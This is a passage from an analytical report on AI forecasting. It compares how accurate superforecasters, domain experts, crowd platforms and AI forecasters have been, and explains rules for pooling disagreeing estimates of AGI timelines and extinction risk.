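The score also combined questions on different subjects. On the questions about AI's abilities, the experts' forecasts were closer to the outcomes than the superforecasters' were, and the experts also gave higher estimates of AI risk. A ranking based on those questions alone might therefore have favored participants who were more worried about AI, but there were too few such questions to rank individuals reliably.

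A clear correlation would have shown only that participants who were accurate on short-range questions tended to give either higher or lower forecasts for 2100 than the others. Readers would still have had to decide whether short-range accuracy was a good reason to trust those forecasts. Without a correlation, that decision hardly matters, because giving more weight to the accurate participants barely changes the overall estimate.

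### Twenty-five years of nuclear forecasts

Philip Tetlock, whose research led to the idea of superforecasters, has one of the few datasets that can test whether forecasting skill extends from short-range to long-range questions. In 1988 and 1997, he asked specialists in world politics how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

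People who had worked on nuclear weapons were more accurate on the nuclear questions than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Their lead also grew on longer-range forecasts. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measured how often a country that acquired nuclear weapons had received a higher probability than one that didn't. Between the 5-year and the 25-year forecasts, this rate fell from 98% to 97% for the nuclear specialists and from 93% to 89% for the others. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else (0.097 against 0.092), and everyone's accuracy fell faster than on the nuclear questions.

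The nuclear result gives the assumption narrow support, since the group that was more accurate at five years had a larger lead at 25. But only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists, and only three countries changed nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that the two subjects differed because expertise helps most when events have regular causes that outsiders can't easily see. A country needs certain technology and certain motives to build a bomb, and specialists know what to look for, whereas borders change for too many different reasons for expertise to help as much. Nobody knows which of the two an AI catastrophe would resemble, because there are no past cases to study.

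The 1997 group also forecast whether a nuclear weapon would be used in combat, over periods of up to a century. The nuclear specialists gave lower probabilities than the others for the first 25 years, and these proved more accurate. For 50 years the specialists gave 29% and the others 30%, and for 100 years they gave 40% and 42%. As in the XPT, knowing who had forecast well didn't help with the distant questions, because the better forecasters gave nearly the same answers as the rest.

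### Do top forecasters beat experts in other fields?

People often justify trusting superforecasters with the claim that they beat US intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts had classified information. Arb, a research consultancy, traced the claim in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) and found that the study behind it had combined the two groups' forecasts in different ways. The analysts traded in a prediction market, while a formula combined the amateurs' forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records and then pushing the result towards 0 or 100%. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), by the same consultancy, puts the amateurs' lead in a fair comparison at 10%, which wasn't statistically significant.

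The amateurs weren't all superforecasters either, as the formula drew on a much larger pool of ordinary participants. Good Judgment acknowledges in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

Arb found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It covered 217 questions about infectious diseases, and the experienced forecasters were about 3% better than the experts. Experts who were also experienced forecasters did best. The experts had all volunteered to forecast, so they may have been better at it than most of their colleagues.

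Academic standing seems to be a poor guide to accuracy. In *Predicting experimental results*, experts and non-experts forecast the outcomes of an experiment. Experts did better as a group, but those with more citations or higher rank were no more accurate than other experts. The researchers also identified a set of non-experts who beat the experts on forecasts not used to select them.

These studies suggest that superforecasters have at most a small advantage on questions that resolve soon. Arb thought expertise might matter more in machine learning, where forecasters need to understand the technology, but was only 40% confident of this. The XPT's AI results have since given the idea some support. One of Arb's two leaders also helps lead the forecasting group Samotsvety, so the consultancy had no obvious reason to play down forecasters' abilities.

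### Predicting other people's forecasts

The XPT paid participants partly for predicting one another's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

Under this reward, known as reciprocal scoring, people who can't coordinate have to guess what a group of careful strangers will conclude. If the strangers are trying to be accurate, the best guess is usually whatever the evidence supports. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to different rewards. Those paid for matching superforecasters' predictions were slightly less accurate than those paid for matching the real outcome, but the difference wasn't significant. They also took as much time and consulted as many sources. The people paid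 for matching superforecasters may have assumed that superforecasters would be close to the truth.

Some evidence also links the skill to ordinary accuracy. A comment under Arb's review quotes a later paper in which measures that compare individuals with the consensus were among the best predictors of who would forecast well.

But when the group is wrong, a person can predict its forecasts accurately without predicting the outcome. In 2022, someone who shared the other participants' low expectations for AI's mathematics scores could have predicted their forecasts well and still been wrong about the scores. No outcome will ever correct the group on extinction, so a high score on that question shows only that a person knows what the others think.

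The measure may also favor low estimates automatically. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the XPT's strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. Most people's estimates were close to zero, so someone who believed the risk was 30% and expected others to partly agree would miss by much more than someone who believed it was zero. If the scoring counts errors in percentage points, this alone would link low estimates to good scores, whoever is right about the risk.

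Another survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), found little connection between what experts believed about computers that could have experiences of their own and how well they predicted their colleagues' answers. The exception was beliefs about how quickly such minds would multiply once they existed. The survey scored each person on only two predictions, so it could easily have missed a real relationship.

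### The case for each source

Across many subjects, superforecasters' probabilities have matched how often events happen. They usually start from base rates, which keeps them from giving too much weight to a vivid story. This habit helps on most questions, as shown by the XPT, where a rule that predicted no change was more accurate than the typical participant.

Short-range accuracy is a weaker guide when the question is about a disaster that has never happened. Anyone who gives such a disaster a very low probability will have an excellent record until it occurs. The nuclear specialists of 1997 had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.01 on nuclear war, compared with 0.06 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. Which group scored better depended entirely on whether a war broke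 out, and nobody can say how close that came to happening.

The statistician Nassim Taleb and coauthors have made a similar objection, that success in tournaments doesn't qualify anyone to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the superforecasting research was never meant to show that it does. This defends the research, but it also means that the research can't be used to support an estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction.

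**Domain experts** know how the technology works, so they can recognize when the past has become a poor guide, which probably helped them on AI benchmarks. The nuclear specialists didn't exaggerate the dangers in their field, as experts are often suspected of doing to make their work seem important. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of getting nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters.

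But AI experts' knowledge may not cover what matters most. Someone can understand how a model learns without knowing how governments will react to an accident or whether companies will cooperate. Some people also became experts on AI's risks because they already feared AI. Short-range results can't easily expose any resulting errors. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made forecasts much like everyone else's at short range and unusually extreme ones only at long range.

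Users of crowd platforms can update their forecasts at any time, so they have decades to correct a wrong forecast about 2050. IFP gives examples of this working well and badly. Metaculus users beat a panel of experts at predicting COVID-19 cases and deaths in the US. But they didn't give a Russian invasion of Ukraine more than a 50% chance until mid-February 2022, although US intelligence had been warning about it since December.

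Correction requires news that bears on the answer, and decades may pass without any that settles how likely extinction is. The scoring may also push long-range forecasts in one direction. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) found strong evidence that impatience affects real forecasts on Metaculus. Suppose a user thinks an event has a 30% chance of happening next year, and that otherwise the question will resolve as "no" in ten years. If a penalty in ten years bothers the user only 60% as much as one next year, the forecast *f* that minimizes the expected Brier penalty is:

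*f* = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 42%

The user therefore does best by entering 42%, because being proved wrong early hurts more. This would make forecast dates for new technology too early and estimates of risk too high. The measured effect was probably small, since few users work this out, but the study sampled mostly short-range questions and predicts more distortion at long range.

### Why good benchmark forecasts may not carry over

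People can forecast a benchmark score by extending the trend in recent scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates what AI can do from how widely people deploy it and how far it transforms society. Benchmarks measure only what AI can do. AI Digest's respondents were close on most benchmarks for 2025, but their forecast of AI companies' revenue was only about half the actual figure. Even revenue is much easier to forecast than a catastrophe, because it has a past trend.

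Whether a catastrophe happens also depends on how people respond to more capable AI. Someone who correctly expects fast progress could conclude that there will be too little time to prepare, or that AI will soon be good enough to help with safety research. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration nearly agreed about what AI would be able to do by 2100 but still disagreed greatly about the risk. Knowing exactly what AI will be able to do would therefore not resolve most of that disagreement.

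### The questions due in 2030

The XPT's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after participants answered. The Forecasting Research Institute lists these among them:

- **AI and the economy:** whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists, when the first publicly known advanced AI appears, US spending on computer research and development, labor force participation in OECD countries, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services.
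- **Climate:** global surface temperature, the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the amount of carbon dioxide that machines capture from the air, and the share of electricity from solar and wind.
- **Other risks:** whether nuclear weapons cause significant casualties, and how many international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths are declared. Both groups expected about two.

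The economic questions will be especially useful because they test whether the people who were right about benchmarks were also right about AI's wider effects. The Bostrom question will provide much evidence only if the answer is yes. The AI experts gave a yes a 9% chance and the superforecasters gave it 1%, so a yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (99% ÷ 91%).

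The institute can then check whether participants who did well on the questions that resolved by 2025 also did well on the 2030 questions, and whether the best forecasters over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk. It plans to repeat the comparison with questions that resolve in 2050.

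## How should the forecasts be weighed together?

Anyone who has to act before the 2030 questions resolve needs a way to combine forecasts that disagree. A sensible procedure has six steps:

1. **Put the forecasts on one event and deadline.** Some conversions need only arithmetic, such as putting back the chance that LEAP's panel never recognizes AGI. Others need a guess, such as how much of ESPAI's "extinction or disempowerment" is extinction. If the guess would decide the answer, leave the source out.
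2. **Update old forecasts or discount them.** If a group has answered the same question again, use only its latest answer. Moving an old forecast by as much as some other source has moved turns it into a partial copy of that source, so it is better to give it less weight.
3. **Allow for overlap.** The XPT and LEAP drew superforecasters from much the same pool. If both panels' answers go in, average the two first and count the result as one source.
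4. **Choose weights.** Start with equal weights and depart from them only when a source has a better record on the same kind of question.
5. **Pool the forecasts** with one of the rules below.
6. **Widen the result for shared error.** Averaging doesn't remove the errors that the sources have in common.

Most writing on the subject is about the fifth step, but the earlier ones often change the answer more.

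### The pooling rules

The median suits large groups in which some people rush, because one careless answer can't move it far. But it ignores how far the other forecasts are from the middle, so it loses what a well-informed minority knows. Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2016), in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, note that paying attention to contrarian minorities has improved pooled forecasts. People who expected fast progress in AI have often been such a minority.

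The **arithmetic mean** adds up the probabilities and divides by their number:

*p* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends using the arithmetic mean of the probabilities when one expert is right, the others add nothing, and you can't tell which one is right. The arithmetic mean also keeps related forecasts consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The arithmetic mean gives each event one third, for a total of 100%. The geometric mean of odds, the main alternative, gives each about 32.5%, for a total of about 97.5%.

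A commenter on the essay replied with a lottery example. If nine people put your chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth person says one in ten, the arithmetic mean is about 1%, and you would wrongly conclude that a cheap ticket is a bargain.

The **geometric mean of odds** first turns each probability into odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*). It then multiplies the odds, takes the *n*th root and converts back:

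*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and *p* = *O* / (1 + *O*)

The geometric mean of odds responds much more than the arithmetic mean to very low and very high forecasts. In Adamczewski's example, pooling 1% with 10% gives 5.5% by the arithmetic mean and 3.2% by the geometric mean of odds. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%.

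That helps if extreme forecasts reflect better information. Another commenter on the essay simulated experts who follow the same stream of news but stop at different times. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts. The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean in most versions.

The geometric mean of odds has a drawback when extreme forecasts are careless, because a single answer of 0% makes the whole pool 0%. Adamczewski couldn't use it on ESPAI because many researchers' fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100% for almost any year. Capping the answers avoids the problem, but then the result depends on the cap. With every answer limited to between 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds was roughly equal to the arithmetic mean.

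**Extremizing** pushes a pooled probability away from 50% by raising its odds to a power *d* greater than 1:

*O*′ = *O*^*d*

Suppose two experts start at 50%, and each then finds separate evidence that brings their forecast down to 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would reach odds of 1 to 9, or 10%. Every ordinary average gives 25%, but extremizing with *d* = 2 gives the correct 10%. If both experts had read the same report, 25% would be correct and *d* should be 1. The right value of *d* therefore depends on how much of the evidence is separate.

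It also matters where the experts started. If they had begun at 10% and separate evidence had raised each of them to 25%, the combined answer would be 50%. A more general formula handles this by pushing the pool away from the starting odds *B* instead of from even odds:

*O*′ = *B* × (*O* / *B*)^*d*

In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) looked for the power that does best when an adversary decides what each expert knows. No rule can guarantee much in general, but if each additional expert adds less new information than the one before, the best power for a large group is about 1.73.

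### What happened when someone tested them

Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, compared the rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The table gives the average logarithmic penalty, so lower is better. Sevilla calculated each rule once with equal weights and once with Metaculus' extra weight for recent forecasts:

| Rule | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
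|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.439 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.418 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.410 | 0.370 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized | 0.391 | 0.350 |

Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the results of every rule, and made more difference than switching between the first three rules. A penalty of 0.439 is equivalent to assigning a 64% probability to what happened. Weighting by recency raises that to 68%, and then switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds raises it only to 69%. This is the best evidence for dealing with stale forecasts before choosing a formula.

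Sevilla picked the powers in the last row, 1.50 and 1.55, because they worked best on these questions, so they would probably do a little worse on new ones. But Neyman and Roughgarden's power, which wasn't fitted to the data, scored almost the same (0.351 with recency weights). Pushing the forecasts away from 36%, the share of the questions that resolved as yes, gave a better score of 0.340, though nobody could have known that share exactly in advance.

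Neyman cautioned that the theory concerns estimates of quantities, not probabilities, and that the power should ultimately come from data. He also suspected that extremizing makes less sense when forecasts are close together, because the forecasters then probably know the same things. AI forecasts from different sources draw on much the same public evidence, so there is little reason to extremize a pool of them.

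The test also covered dozens of people answering the same question on one site. Nobody has run a comparable test on a platform, a survey and a panel, because forecasters in the three have rarely answered the same question.

### A worked example: extinction from AI

The median forecasts for extinction were 0.38% among the XPT's superforecasters, 3% among its domain experts, and 5% among the researchers ESPAI surveyed in 2023. The median of these three figures is 3%, and their arithmetic mean is 2.8%. Taking the geometric mean of odds means first converting the probabilities to odds of 0.0038, 0.0309 and 0.0526. The product of these odds is about 0.0000062, and its cube root is 0.0184, which converts back to a probability of 1.8%.

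The result of extremizing this pool can depend heavily on the starting point, and the data don't show which starting point is right. With a power of 1.5, pushing away from 50% gives 0.25%, lower than any of the three forecasts. But nobody starts from even odds on human extinction. If the forecasters began at one in 10,000 and the evidence raised their estimates, the same power gives 20%, four times the highest forecast.

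Even the plain averages are suspect, because they omit the first step of the procedure. ESPAI's 5% covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment over the 100 years from 2023. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 3.9% by 2100. Estimating the risk of extinction alone requires a guess. One commenter on the adversarial collaboration thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. Applying that ratio gives about 0.8%.

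| Rule | All three as published | ESPAI converted to 0.8% | XPT groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

One person's guess about what one source means cuts the median by almost three quarters. The last column is the most defensible because both groups answered the same question with the same deadline, but its "pool" is just a point between two groups that still disagreed after months of argument.

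The choice of summary statistic within each source also matters. ESPAI's mean for the 100-year question was 14.4%, and using it instead of the median raises the arithmetic mean of the three sources from 2.8% to 5.9%. A reader who sees only "about 2%" can't tell how many such choices went into it. All three forecasts also date from 2022 and 2023, before most of the progress that has since surprised people.

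### How reviewers have weighted the sources

Epoch AI published the most explicit set of weights, in a literature review that includes forecasts up to January 2023. Eight staff members judged how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated about transformative AI or AGI. Epoch AI then averaged their weights:

| Source | Average weight | Range among staff | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
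| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 | 60% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 0.14–0.40 | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 0.05–0.47 | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy | 0.12 | 0.02–0.25 | 44% |
| ESPAI, 2022 edition | 0.08 | 0.01–0.18 | 40% |

The weighted geometric mean of odds gave a 57% chance by 2050 and a median date of 2045. The weights made little difference, even though Samotsvety counted five times as much as a survey of 738 researchers. Equal weights would have given about 53%, and so would an unweighted arithmetic mean. All the forecasts lay between 40% and 63%, so almost any method would have given a similar answer.

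Epoch AI pooled five explicit models separately, and the result depended heavily on the weights. Cotra's model of computing power gave a 47% chance by 2050, while the others gave between 8% and 25%. The pooled chance by 2050 ranges from about 16% to 41%, depending on which staff member's weights you use. The published median was 2089, 44 years later than the median for the judgment-based forecasts.

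The review combined the models' forecasts with the arithmetic mean because the models start from different assumptions. Each model's weight is then the chance that its assumptions are right, and the overall probability is the weighted sum. The review combined people's forecasts with the geometric mean of odds because each person had tried to take everything into account. This is a sensible rule of thumb, though the two kinds of forecast aren't always clearly distinct, since Cotra's personal forecast relied heavily on Cotra's own model.

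None of these AGI forecasts has resolved, so the weights can only be checked indirectly. The low weight on ESPAI's 2022 edition looks justified by its poor record on specific milestones. Metaculus got the second-highest weight, and its users then forecast the 2023 benchmarks well. The case for Samotsvety's weight is less clear, because its members had badly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. Cotra's model got half the weight given to models, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, it underestimated an important input, the yearly growth in effective compute (which counts both better algorithms and more computing power).

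80,000 Hours listed each group's strengths and weaknesses and gave all of them "some weight", without assigning numbers. It argues that if 30% of experts said your plane was going to explode and 70% said it wouldn't, you wouldn't treat the lack of consensus as a reason to board. By the same reasoning, preparing for AGI is justified because a substantial minority expect it soon.

The review's author, Benjamin Todd, later judged that company leaders had come closest on recent progress. The review had praised their view of upcoming systems but marked them down for hype, selection bias and a lack of forecasting expertise. Those are still good reasons for caution, but anyone who gave the leaders no weight because of them would have excluded the group Todd found most accurate. Also, if weights aren't quantified, nobody can work out afterwards exactly how well they did.

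### AI forecasters as a fourth source

Until recently, getting a good forecast on a question that no platform or panel had asked required hiring people for weeks. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described asking an AI system from FutureSearch whether respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system read hundreds of sources and gave a probability of 7%, taking five minutes and costing $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

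There is now little doubt that the best AI systems are accurate on ordinary questions. They have matched an older set of superforecasts on ForecastBench and done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer 2026 Cup. According to de Neufville, a bot was in first place by 20 August, and AI systems went on to finish first and second. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude to be only about six months behind the specialized systems.

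These results come from questions like who will win an election. Alexander lists three kinds of question on which the systems have proved much less:

- **Conditional questions** ask what will happen if something else happens first. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on these. Experts Alexander spoke to thought it still trailed top superforecasters, and the institute is working on a new test.
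- **Causal questions** ask what difference an action would make. These are hard to score because history happens only once. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.
- **Questions about AI progress** have defeated people and machines alike. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September.

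The third weakness matters most here. An AI forecaster reads what people have published, so it can share their blind spots. The 5% forecast came a year after LEAP's experts answered and only months before the proof, but it was little better than the roughly 4% their answers implied.

AI systems shouldn't count as several independent sources either. The two companies' answers on colds may be close because similar models drew on similar pages. AI systems may also start from a market price, and pooling a Polymarket price with a forecast that started from it counts the price twice. Dominus found that 442 of the forecasters tested on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were given.

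It also helps to be selective about whose forecasts to combine, because adding forecasters improves the result only if they contribute more than noise. In Metaculus' summer contest, Wilson found that teams of 30 or more bots did worse than a team of the best ten.

A reasonable use of AI forecasters is therefore to fill gaps on short-range questions and to look for evidence that people missed. Their record supports giving them about as much weight as a good panel on such questions, but not using them to settle AGI dates or extinction risk. Astral Codex Ten reached a similar view after asking about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centers. The systems gave the treaty chances of 1% and 2.2%, and the author, whose movement is working for such a treaty, decided that the question was beyond their abilities. The author admits that this looks bad from someone urging others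 to trust AI forecasters, and it shows the risk of choosing weights after seeing the answers.

### Which sources to trust for which question

For **benchmarks over the next year or two**, past results can guide the weighting. Updated forecasts beat old ones, and the XPT's AI experts beat its superforecasters. The results favored the experts by at least 3.7 to 1, so someone who began with equal trust in the two groups would now give the experts about 79% of the weight (3.7 ÷ 4.7). A good starting point is to average the latest community prediction, if at least a few dozen people have answered, with a recent forecast from people who follow AI closely. Most past forecasts were too low, but whether to raise the average for that reason is a matter of judgment, because forecasters have also read about those errors and may already have corrected for them.

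**Economic effects** need separate forecasts because benchmark scores are a poor guide to them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task length that benchmarks imply models can manage with the length that OpenAI and Google report from their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Yet AI companies' revenue grew faster than nearly everyone expected, while forecasters who expected no large effect on jobs or output by now were right. The evidence therefore supports raising forecasts of revenue but not of unemployment. LEAP is the natural source for economic forecasts because its questions cover work and adoption directly, though few of its forecasts can be checked yet.

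No forecast of an AGI date has resolved, so any weights are mostly judgment. LEAP's superforecasters answered in 2026, so their forecasts should replace those of the XPT's superforecasters from 2022. ESPAI's 2023 dates deserve less weight because they are older and changed so much with the question's wording. Metaculus and LEAP's experts should get equal weight for now, because nothing in their records clearly favors either one over such a long range.

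For **catastrophe**, it isn't even known which way to adjust the weights. Accuracy on the XPT's resolved questions barely correlated with participants' estimates of risk, so track records give no reason to prefer the low estimates or the high ones. The outcome also depends on politics, where forecasts have been worse. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story about AI's future, whose technical predictions held up well while most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture didn't. Reporting each group's estimate separately is more honest than publishing one pooled figure.

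### The case against pooling

Some forecasts arguably shouldn't be pooled. In February 2025 Metaculus users gave general AI a 75% chance by April 2038, while the LEAP experts' answers from spring 2026 imply about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039. The two groups were forecasting different things, and each of the averages comes out a little below 50%, which is neither group's view. Averaging has the same problem within ESPAI, whose researchers were deeply divided over full automation.

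*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, recommends that planners treat AGI forecasts the way defense officials treat a possible war over Taiwan. Those officials choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and demanding and plan for them, without first averaging their views on the chance of war. The review recommends deciding in advance what would prompt a rethink, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research. It also recommends finding out whether experts disagree about facts, models or values, which a pooled number can't show.

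But scenarios don't remove the need for probabilities. A government with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on each scenario, and its choice implies a view of how likely each one is. *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that decisions depend on probabilities, not on log odds. If a measure would halve the risk of extinction, its value is proportional to that risk, so a planner who trusts two estimates equally should use their arithmetic mean. For the XPT's two groups the mean is 1.7%, and the experts' 3% accounts for nearly all of it.

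Before pooling the forecasts, it is therefore worth checking whether their differences would change the decision. If a safety measure is worth its cost at a risk of 0.38%, it is also worth it at 3% or 5%, so nobody has to settle which group is right. If it is worth its cost only above 2%, the decision depends on how much to trust each group, which no pooling formula can determine.
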